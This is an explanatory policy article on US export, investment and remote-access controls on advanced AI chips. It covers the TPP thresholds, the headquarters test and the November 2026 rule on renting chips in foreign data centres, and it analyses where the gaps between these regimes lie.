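# How the gaps between AI export, investment and access controls are exploited, and how they could be closed

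## What each control regime covers and what triggers it

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, who may receive them and for what purpose. The United States has long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses. In October 2022 it extended them to the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly to keep those chips out of China. Since then US agencies have limited American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, written and later withdrawn a control on AI models, and set conditions on foreign data centres that rent out chips.

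Each measure applies to something different, whether an item, a company, a place, a payment or a service. A buyer blocked by one measure can therefore sometimes get the restricted capability by a route that none of them covers. For example, a Chinese AI developer that could not buy a restricted chip could for years rent time on the same chip in another country. Such a route is a gap between regimes, and it exists because the drafters of each measure assumed that another would cover it.

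Most of the US rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

### Why the controls centre on computing power

Developers train an AI model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, through an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. Using the finished model, called inference, takes further arithmetic for each answer. Specialised chips do this work, mainly graphics processors (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. A developer with more of these chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users.

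The first chip controls, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), rested on a military argument: China was putting vast resources into modernising its forces, partly by drawing civilian technology into defence work, and advanced chips and supercomputers would help it. Four years later, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency argued more broadly that large volumes of computing power let developers train and run models that could support weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (BIS now writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where it used to write "AI", following an executive order. The chips are the same.)

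Chips are also easier to control than data and algorithms, which copy easily and cross borders unseen. A chip is a physical object that few companies can make and that customs officers can, at least in principle, count. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that China's output of AI chips would reach only 1–4% of American production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. On its figures, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled. Unlimited sales of one older Nvidia chip, the H200, would cut that lead to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Both ranges are wide because they depend on assumptions about Chinese demand and the kind of arithmetic that developers use. Given those assumptions, and because IFP argues for tight controls, the direction of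 the effect is more reliable than its size.

Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry faster. IFP responds that Beijing is pursuing self-sufficiency anyway, through subsidies and orders to buy domestic chips, so foreign chips would add to China's supply and displace few domestic chips.

### Licences and the reach of US law

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular exporter to send particular items to a particular recipient. Most exports don't need one. When a rule requires one, the chance of approval depends on BIS's review policy for that kind of case. A "presumption of denial" means BIS starts by assuming it will refuse the application, while in "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its facts. Some rules contain licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if it meets fixed conditions, such as notifying BIS beforehand.

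The H200 shows how much a control's effect depends on the licence review policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for sales of the chip to China but moved applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An applicant must certify, among other things, that American customers will face no delay, that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the chips. It must also list remote users with links to any of eight places, including China and Russia. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) put the performance gap created by existing controls at 23.6 times and estimated that the policy changes then proposed could shrink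 it to 3.54 times.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind these controls, lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so a chip stays under US rules after its first sale. Congress also freed BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before a rule takes effect, so the November 2026 rule could take effect three days after BIS filed it.

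The EAR also cover some foreign-made goods, which matters because many of the chips in question never enter the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H200, for example, and a buyer in a third country can receive it straight from Asia. A foreign-made product falls under the EAR if controlled American components make up more than a set share of its value. Below that share, the American content is "de minimis" and does not by itself bring the product under the EAR. Under the foreign direct product rule, even a product with no American parts is covered if its maker produced it directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from such technology. Since chip factories around the world depend on American tools and software, this rule gives BIS very broad reach, and the agency has kept adding versions of it, as in its *Foreign-Produced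 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), points out that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the version for advanced chips in November 2026. BIS did so while repealing most of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which had introduced worldwide licensing but was never enforced. A chip that is subject to the EAR needs a licence only if one of the triggers below applies.

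### The item: total processing performance

BIS keeps a catalogue of controlled goods in which every entry has a code. Advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. Its thresholds date from October 2023, when BIS published them in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and they rest on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

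MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can theoretically perform each second. The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip contains several processing units, their TPPs add up. Manufacturers' datasheets already count both operations, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS), times the bit length.

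SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* lists Nvidia's B200, a "Blackwell" generation chip, at 2,250 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, which is 7.5 times the main threshold of 4,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps the result fairly stable across number formats, because a chip usually works about twice as fast on numbers half as long. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. Where the formats give different results, the highest counts.

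Exporters must also leave out gains from "sparsity", a shortcut by which a chip skips multiplications by zero. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives the H200 3,958 TFLOPS against 296 for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and concludes that the H200 is 13 times as fast. But the H200 figure includes sparsity, which doubles it. Without sparsity, the H200's speed is 1,979 TFLOPS at 8 bits and its TPP is about 15,800, or 6.7 times that of the H20. This TPP is below the ceiling of 21,000 that BIS set for case-by-case review in January 2026.

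A second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. It covers chips with modest total performance but high performance for their size, which a buyer could combine in larger numbers. BIS places a data-centre chip in the top class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A lower class, for which exporters could sometimes use an exception after notifying BIS, begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, fall outside the entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

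The H20 shows how a chip can be built to fall just under a fixed threshold. Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400. Nvidia based it on the silicon of the H100, a close relative of the H200. That die measures 814 square millimetres, so the H20's performance density is about 2.9, which is also below the 3.2 threshold. Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 ran AI workloads between 3.3 and 6.69 times slower than the H100, but *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank IFP, argued that it was 20% faster at inference. Both claims can be true of different tasks, because processing speed usually limits training, while the speed at which a chip reads its memory (its memory bandwidth) usually limits inference. TPP measures only processing speed. BIS later accounted for this in its case-by-case policy of January 2026, which caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes per second as well as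 capping TPP.

Buyers can get around any per-chip threshold by linking many weaker chips together. IFP calculated that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match the training power of a cluster of newer Nvidia chips at roughly 50% extra cost. A per-chip limit therefore makes computing power more expensive but does not cap the total, so some rules also count aggregate TPP, the sum over all the chips involved.

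### The destination and the named company

The controls on chips in entry 3A090 also depend on the destination, which BIS classifies by country group. Since 2023 they have covered shipments to Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except to close allies that also appear in a D group. D:1 contains countries of national-security concern, D:4 countries of missile-technology concern, and D:5 countries under a US arms embargo, including China (with Hong Kong). BIS treats Macau the same way. In November 2026 it added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that a legally exported chip moves on to a forbidden place, user or use. In those five countries, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from these controls if the exporter reports the shipment.

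A destination rule is simple to apply because every shipment has an address, but it is blunt because it depends only on that address. It covers shipments to a Malaysian hospital but not to a Chinese company's branch in an unlisted country.

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people whom BIS and other US agencies consider a threat to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them goods that would otherwise not require one. The requirement still applies if a listed buyer takes delivery abroad, but an unlisted sister company may be able to order in its own name. BIS tried to close that route with the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends a listing to companies at least half-owned by listed ones. BIS has suspended the rule until January 10, 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

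### The headquarters test

Under the headquarters test, BIS classifies a buyer by where it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. A data centre in Germany that belongs to a Shenzhen-based company therefore counts as Chinese. The test applies regardless of the delivery address, unlike a destination rule, and BIS does not have to identify the company first, as it does for the Entity List.

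BIS introduced the test for advanced chips in late 2023, but an accident of drafting later put it in doubt. The AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement from one section of the EAR to another, and when BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) explains that this finding could not force BIS to enforce anything, but it added to the confusion.

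BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance issued on May 31 that sales to companies with Chinese parents still need a licence anywhere in the world. Exporters had had reason to question this for a year. BIS also said that "bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had, but it did not define "bona fide".

Combined with the January 2026 policy, the test has an odd result. An application to send H200s from the United States to a user in Shanghai now gets case-by-case review, but one to send them to the same company's office in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial.

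### The end use and the exporter's knowledge

Some licence requirements depend on what the recipient will do with the goods. Since October 2022 BIS has restricted certain items, even ones below the chip thresholds, when they are meant for a supercomputer in China. The remote access rule of November 2026 likewise requires licences for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

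Exporters cannot observe how a product will be used in the future, so end-use controls depend on their "knowledge". The EAR define this to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. BIS may infer that awareness from evidence that a company disregarded facts in front of it or deliberately avoided learning them. A seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking why a newly founded trading firm wants several thousand GPUs. In its November 2026 rule, BIS spells out the duty to check whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own a customer, and places that duty on data centres and foreign chip factories as well as exporters.

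One shipment can meet several triggers. Suppose a dealer sells H200s to a data centre in Malaysia. Before November 2026, the dealer needed no licence in practice if the operator was an independent Malaysian company. The headquarters test applied if the operator had a parent in Beijing, and the Entity List restrictions applied if the operator was listed. If the operator was independent but planned to rent all its capacity to a Beijing company, no trigger clearly applied, and this was the most important gap of the period. Today the destination alone triggers a licence requirement, and so does the planned rental if it is large enough.

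### The regimes beside chip licensing

The Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, bar American investors from some deals with Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require them to report others. The rules apply only when an American invests, so a Chinese company can raise the same sum from investors elsewhere without triggering them.

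Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model, so a copied file can be worth as much as the chips that produced it. The AI Diffusion Rule created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), by the law firm Wiley Rein, the entry would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions for allied countries. The rule also extended the foreign direct product rule to models trained abroad on controlled chips. BIS removed the entry in November 2026 and did not replace it.

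Cloud computing long fell outside the EAR because renting out a computer moves no goods. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes how BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity was not an export. The remote access rule narrows that position by attaching conditions to the chips in the data centre, but the rental service itself still needs no licence. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, an unusual arrangement for a regulation that BIS must enforce.

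AI companies that offer models over the internet add private restrictions through their terms of service. These terms can exclude users by country or ownership and can forbid distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A customer who breaks them breaks a contract and may lose the account, but no government agency is involved unless another law also applies.

| Regime | What it controls | Who decides | Who must comply | What it leaves out |
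|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip licences | Chips above the TPP and density thresholds, by destination and headquarters | BIS | Exporters, re-exporters and anyone who transfers the chips abroad | Chips below the thresholds; most buyers outside the listed countries without a D:5 or Macau parent |
| Entity List | Exports to named foreign companies and persons | BIS with other US agencies | The same parties | Unlisted affiliates, while the Affiliates Rule is suspended |
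| Remote access rule | Chips in data centres that serve D:5 or Macau companies | BIS; written by the Treasury and National Security Council | Exporters and data-centre operators | Access up to 12 million aggregate TPP; commercial recommender systems |
| Outbound investment rules | Deals with Chinese companies in certain technologies | Treasury | US investors | Money from other countries' investors; ordinary sales and services |
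| Weight controls | Unpublished weights of the largest models (entry removed in November 2026) | BIS | Nobody at present | All model weights, as a category of their own |
| Terms of service | Use of a company's hosted models | Each AI company | Its customers | Rival companies' models; weights that anyone can download |

### Regulatory arbitrage and the limits of the law

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a transaction so that it falls under lighter rules while its practical effect stays the same. The term comes from finance, where a bank might move loans into a separate company to hold less capital against them. In export control, the classic example is renting chips instead of buying them. Both let a developer use the chips for as many hours as it can pay for, but for years only the purchase counted as an export.

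Whether anyone takes such a detour depends on how burdensome it is compared with the obstacle it avoids. A developer that faces a presumption of denial will accept higher prices, slower connections and substantial legal work. Closing one route often moves developers to the next easiest, so the number of closed gaps is a poor measure of how much access remains.

Many uses of a gap are lawful. Nvidia broke no rule when it designed the H20 to fall just below the control threshold, and a cloud company that rented chips to a Chinese customer could cite BIS's own opinions in support. Governments can stop such conduct only by changing the rule, as the United States eventually did in both cases, and by December 2025 the H20 needed a licence for China. A dealer who ships H200s to China without a licence, or names a false end user on the paperwork, however, violates an existing rule, and the remedy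 is enforcement. Until there is a conviction, a guilty plea or an admission by the company, a violation reported in an indictment or a newspaper investigation remains an allegation.

The legality of some conduct is disputed, often because the item trigger and the end-use trigger lead to different results. The H20 was under the thresholds, but IFP argued that BIS could already block it under the supercomputer rule, and that some of Nvidia's sales raised red flags the company had a duty to investigate. The same problem has now arisen over rentals. Alongside the remote access rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. If BIS is right, some operators who believed they were using a gap were breaking the law.

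## Renting restricted chips in foreign data centres

A developer that rents computing power never takes possession of a chip. It sends its code and data over the internet to a data centre, which runs the computation and sends back the results. Until November 2026, renting was the easiest lawful way for a Chinese company to use chips that BIS would not let it buy.

### Why renting was lawful

The EAR control items (goods, software and technology), and most of their requirements apply when an item is exported. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* lists what BIS has counted as an export: shipping hardware abroad, sending software code abroad, or offering software for download there. Supplying computing capacity is none of these, and on that logic BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a written answer to a question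 about how its rules apply, that supplying it through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

BIS took the same view of software on American servers. A foreigner could use a controlled program over the internet without any export taking place, as long as that person could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Both opinions date from well before BIS controlled AI chips. Once those controls began in October 2022, the opinions left a Shanghai company able to use chips in another country that BIS would not let it import. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that BIS had been trying for 15 years to clarify how export controls apply to the cloud, and that the chip controls drew attention to what many saw as a gap in the agency's powers.

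The opinions covered the rental service but did not excuse an exporter who shipped chips knowing they would serve a prohibited end use. In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also warned companies about the consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. It tied that warning to its older restrictions on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so an operator with an ordinary commercial customer in China could reasonably conclude that nothing had changed.

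### Chinese renters and the review of August 2026

iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, provides an early documented case. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips from cloud providers and other third parties. The listing blocked sales to iFlytek but not rentals. CSIS also mentions an accusation that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought banned components through intermediaries. That would be a different matter, since a purchase on behalf of a listed company can break the rules where a rental did not.

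By 2026 Chinese customers had become important to some neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia at one point said it would not sell to customers who rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Nvidia would have had little reason to set this limit unless some of its customers were near it.

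This trade became a political problem after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model's benchmark scores came close to those of the newest American systems. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot in a public post of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of using the same kind of chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, relays a Bloomberg report that the official had not coordinated the post with the Commerce Department. Both charges remain allegations. Buying the chips would have been a violation, but renting them in Thailand was probably legal at the time.

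A few days later the enforcement arm of BIS began a review and started two lists of countries. One covered places where black markets sent restricted Nvidia chips into China. The other covered places where Chinese firms used such chips remotely, which was unusual for an enforcement office to track because remote use broke no rule.

The administration had not settled on a policy. Some officials had long wanted to end foreign rentals, but the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one to restrict sales to Malaysia and Thailand. President Trump had ruled out sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China but allowed sales of the H200. Stanciuc also questions whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts at all, because Congress built the agency's powers around the movement of goods. By late August officials were nonetheless working on a new draft. Tom's Hardware's *New US export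 controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described it as a cut-down AI Diffusion Rule that industry might see as soon as September. BIS filed the finished rule on November 16.

### How the remote access rule works

The drafters avoided the question of authority over cloud contracts by regulating the chips. The rule created section 744.24 of the EAR, which requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so has "knowledge" that they will be used in a data centre that gives companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or companies with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS calls this a logical extension of the headquarters test, which already requires a licence to sell such companies the chips themselves. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news digest, overstates the rule by describing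 it as treating remote access as an export.

Suppose an independent operator in Japan orders 1,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips and plans to rent 300 of them to a Beijing company. Each B300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so the Beijing company would have access to about 300 × 60,000 = 18,000,000 TPP. That exceeds the threshold, so a seller who knows of the plan needs a licence. BIS describes the requirement as covering all chips destined for the data centre, not just those the Chinese customer will use, so all 1,000 need a licence. If the operator planned to rent the Beijing company only 150 chips, the company would have about 9,000,000 TPP and section 744.24 would not apply.

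Splitting the chips between buildings may not avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster says the rule adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites connected so that they can pool machines, share work and copy each other's data, and so operate as a single facility. The firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could count them as one, and to consider separating the chips that serve D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

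The operator's duties continue after delivery. If the Japanese company has no Chinese customers when it buys the chips but rents 300 to the Beijing company a year later, it needs a licence at that point. No chip has moved, but the EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer within a country. The duty falls on whoever holds the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale. A server maker cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product, because the usual allowance for small shares of American content does not apply.

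BIS chose a weaker threat for rentals that began before the rule. Data centres that already gave D:5 or Macau companies more than the threshold amount must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19 (by February 17, 2027) if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The text does not say that continuing without a licence is itself a violation. One likely reason is that continuing an existing service involves no export or change of use, so BIS has no transaction to license. BIS can still cut off an operator's future supply of chips, which few neoclouds could survive for long.

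Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. On paper, it favours renting over buying. A Chinese company that wants B300s delivered to Shanghai faces a presumption of denial, while an operator in Japan that wants to rent it the same chips gets a case-by-case review. One reason for the difference is that an operator can switch off a customer's access at any time, but nobody can recall a chip from Shanghai. BIS has yet to show how it will use its discretion in these reviews.

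The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or posts a user sees. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without this exemption, companies hosting a Chinese shopping or video platform might have needed licences just for it to serve customers in Europe or Latin America.

BIS also warns that it may restrict imports from countries whose governments tolerate evasion, require licences for more chip exports to those countries or put companies on the Entity List.

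### What 12,000,000 TPP buys

Dividing the threshold by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can use before the rule applies. The rule covers access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, so exactly that amount is still allowed. The speeds below are Nvidia's published figures without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Chips at or below the threshold |
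|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1,979 at 8 bits | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 at 16 bits | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 15,000 at 4 bits | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 |
| Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 140,000 = 85 |

The Rubin row is the least certain. Nvidia gives the chip's speed as 35,000 in training and 50,000 in inference, where the hardware compresses data as it works. BIS excludes gains from sparsity, but it is unclear whether it would treat this compression the same way. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 chips, and one rack comes to 10,080,000 TPP on the lower figure, which is under the threshold, or 14,400,000 on the higher one, which is over it.

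The 757 H100s would fill about 95 standard servers and draw roughly a megawatt, very little beside the largest AI data centres. At 16-bit precision, they would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have begun to control a model's weights. The permitted amount gives 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second at that precision, but real training runs reach perhaps 40% of a chip's theoretical speed, or about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second here. Training at 8 bits would about halve the time. To finish in three months at 16 bits, a developer would need some forty times the permitted amount, working as a single cluster.

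A developer with the permitted amount could still train small models, adapt an existing large model to a new task, run experiments and answer a moderate number of users' questions. The threshold is therefore a serious obstacle to training a leading model abroad but a much smaller one to other uses.

### What the rule leaves out

Inference is easy to split across data centres, because servers in different places can answer different users. A Chinese company could rent up to the threshold from each of several unrelated operators. As Morrison Foerster describes it, the definition of linked data centres concerns how facilities connect to each other, not how much one customer rents in total. But the definition includes "digital links", so BIS might argue that a customer who runs one job across several operators has linked them. Large training runs are harder to split, because the chips must constantly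 exchange results and long distances slow that exchange.

Even within one data centre, it is unclear whether the threshold applies to each customer headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to all such customers together. BIS's explanation of the rule refers in one place to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered there and in another to "companies". Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural and Wiley Rein's the singular. Suppose five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 B300s from the same operator. Each has 6,000,000 TPP, half the threshold, but together they have 30,000,000. The operator needs a licence if the threshold applies to their total, but not if it applies to each customer. In the second case, a neocloud could build its business on many small Chinese customers without a licence.

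TPP measures speed, so it also does not distinguish a customer who uses 300 B300s for an afternoon from one who keeps them for a year, although the second gets far more computing. Cloud companies routinely move customers between machines and let them use spare capacity for short periods. An operator that reads the threshold as a limit at every moment would have to monitor peaks, while one that reads it as an average could allow short bursts well above it. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as key subjects for public comments, which BIS will accept until January 19, 2027.

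Section 744.24 covers chips in entry 3A090, but the H20 falls just outside that entry's combined limits on TPP and performance density. A Chinese company can therefore rent any number of H20s abroad without triggering the rule, although they are slow for training.

A larger omission is data centres inside the United States. BIS writes that the control applies to data centres "wherever located", but it takes effect only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia sells to a buyer in Texas. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) pointed out in *No Red Flags*, an article in the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. American authorities have more power over such a site than over one in Asia, since they can inspect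 it and serve court orders on its owner. But the arrangement still gives a Chinese developer the computing power that the rule is meant to withhold.

The rule is also unclear about companies that sell a model's answers instead of time on a chip. An operator in Japan might run a model on its own B300s and charge a Chinese company for each answer. The customer never controls the chips, so the arrangement looks like an ordinary software service. But BIS's wording covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power supplied "to or for" a company. A cautious lawyer might read "for" as including an operator that dedicates 500 chips to one Chinese customer's questions. The word more clearly covers an operator that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf and sends the company the finished weights.

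A foreign company that runs a Chinese model for customers elsewhere is in a different position. Anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models, and an American or Japanese company that runs one for its own European customers supplies no computing power to the Chinese developer. If it pays the developer a share of the revenue, the answer again depends on how broadly "for" is read. SemiAnalysis predicts, according to AIAIAI.FYI, that Chinese labs will train their models at home and run them overseas. Under the rule, training would depend on chips inside China, but the models could run overseas through small rentals, independent hosts or both.

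The exemption for recommender systems is hard to police because the same chip can rank videos and train a chatbot. Alibaba, for instance, runs a large shopping platform and also develops the Qwen family of AI models. An operator renting it several thousand chips for recommendations would have to find out what the chips were doing, but cloud companies usually promise customers not to look at their workloads. Morrison Foerster adds that the interaction between this exemption and the 90-day clause raises further questions.

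BIS officials may find it hard to settle such points by recalling the rule's intent, because the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

### The dispute over earlier rentals

If BIS's contested claims about earlier rentals are right, some chip sales to neoclouds were violations when they were made, and companies that relied on the advisory opinions could face penalties.

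The operators have a good argument that these services were legal before the rule. Wiley Rein states that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from giving remote access to users in places where the chips themselves would have needed a licence. BIS describes section 744.24 as "new restrictions" and gives existing services 90 days to apply for a licence. It would have had little reason to allow that time if it believed the services were already illegal.

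BIS can answer that the opinions concerned the service, while a violation would be in the sale of the chips. The headquarters test already required a licence for chips destined for a Chinese company anywhere in the world. If a neocloud bought a cluster to one Chinese customer's specification, gave that customer sole use of it for the chips' working life and had no other tenants, an investigator could argue that the customer was the real end user and the neocloud only held the title. BIS's description of the older requirement allows this argument, because it covers exports "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries as well as exports to them. The agency could also rely on its 2022 restrictions on supercomputers, or on its broad definition of knowledge.

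The BIS argument is strongest for a cluster dedicated to one Chinese company under a long contract that the seller knew about, and weakest for a general cloud service with some Chinese customers among many. No court has ruled on it, and BIS may prefer this, because the uncertainty alone gives operators a reason to end their contracts with Chinese customers.

### First effects on the market

The sellers were stricter than the rule requires. Stan, citing a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter, writes that companies selling Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. The rule allows up to 12,000,000 TPP, and Nvidia's own earlier limit had been half of a customer's GPUs. A seller has good reason to go further, because it cannot know whom a neocloud will serve next year, and one large Chinese tenant can create a licence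 requirement for every advanced chip bound for that site. Refusing all such business loses the seller a few customers, whereas a mistake could bring a federal investigation.

Equipment makers took similar steps. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. They add that Dell and Supermicro had reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and that banks had paused loans for related projects. These reports come from trade sources, and neither company has confirmed them publicly. The effects of two measures are also hard to separate here, because the licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries took effect on the same day and would have stopped many of these shipments anyway.

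Operators with Chinese customers began to sell their chips, and thousands of B300s came onto the market within a week, many of them originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. At 60,000 TPP each, 2,000 B300s total 120,000,000 TPP, ten times the threshold, so the threshold was clearly low enough to affect this business. Some Asian data centres looked for American customers to replace the Chinese ones. Stan reports that the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month.

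One would expect that fall in rental prices if Chinese demand left the market and the chips stayed. It makes computing cheaper for everyone else, at least for a while. But the rule may account for only part of the fall, because the month includes several weeks before the rule took effect, and rental prices for AI chips also change as new models and data centres arrive. The price of legal rentals also doesn't show what Chinese developers now pay for the computing power they can still get.

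SemiAnalysis put the wider loss at $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The figure comes from the newsletter's tracking of contracts. It includes delayed business as well as cancellations, so it will overstate the final loss if operators obtain licences or find other customers.

China threatened countermeasures. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, supported the rule and called it "an important step". He said China had exploited such loopholes for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

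### Objections and the Remote Access Security Act

Critics of limits on remote access mostly argue that they would harm the United States. *AI Export Controls*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, accepted that an early version of remote-access legislation would hinder adversaries' military and AI development but warned that it would probably also limit innovation at home. If American cloud companies must check every foreign customer, they spend money that foreign rivals do not, and some customers will leave. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions on China but argues that badly designed ones harm American interests and that politicians have not thought through the consequences.

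Supporters can reply that section 744.24 is narrower than critics feared. It applies to chips abroad and does not cover recommender systems or small customers. Early market evidence also suggests that other customers will rent at least some of the freed capacity, though at lower prices. Supporters have a weaker answer on administrative burden, because sellers with blanket refusals have already turned away Chinese customers whom the rule would have allowed.

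Another objection is that Chinese developers will find other sources of computing power. They can buy domestic chips, turn to smugglers or keep their rentals small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described cloud access as the easiest way for companies to get around the controls on physical chips. If that was right, every alternative is harder, and the rule has raised the cost of training a large model even if it has not prevented it. The size of the increase depends mainly on smuggling. A rule that moved most of the demand from rented chips in Malaysia to smuggled chips in China would leave the United States worse off, because a data centre operator can cut off a tenant's access, which is not possible once a chip has been smuggled.

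Another complaint is that the rules are inconsistent. The US government restricts renting H200s in Japan to a Chinese company, but will consider applications to sell the same company H200s in Shanghai. BIS can reply that both now get case-by-case review, and that the January 2026 policy on H200 sales already required applicants to list certain remote users. That answers the legal objection but not the strategic question of why a chip too sensitive to rent freely should be for sale at all.

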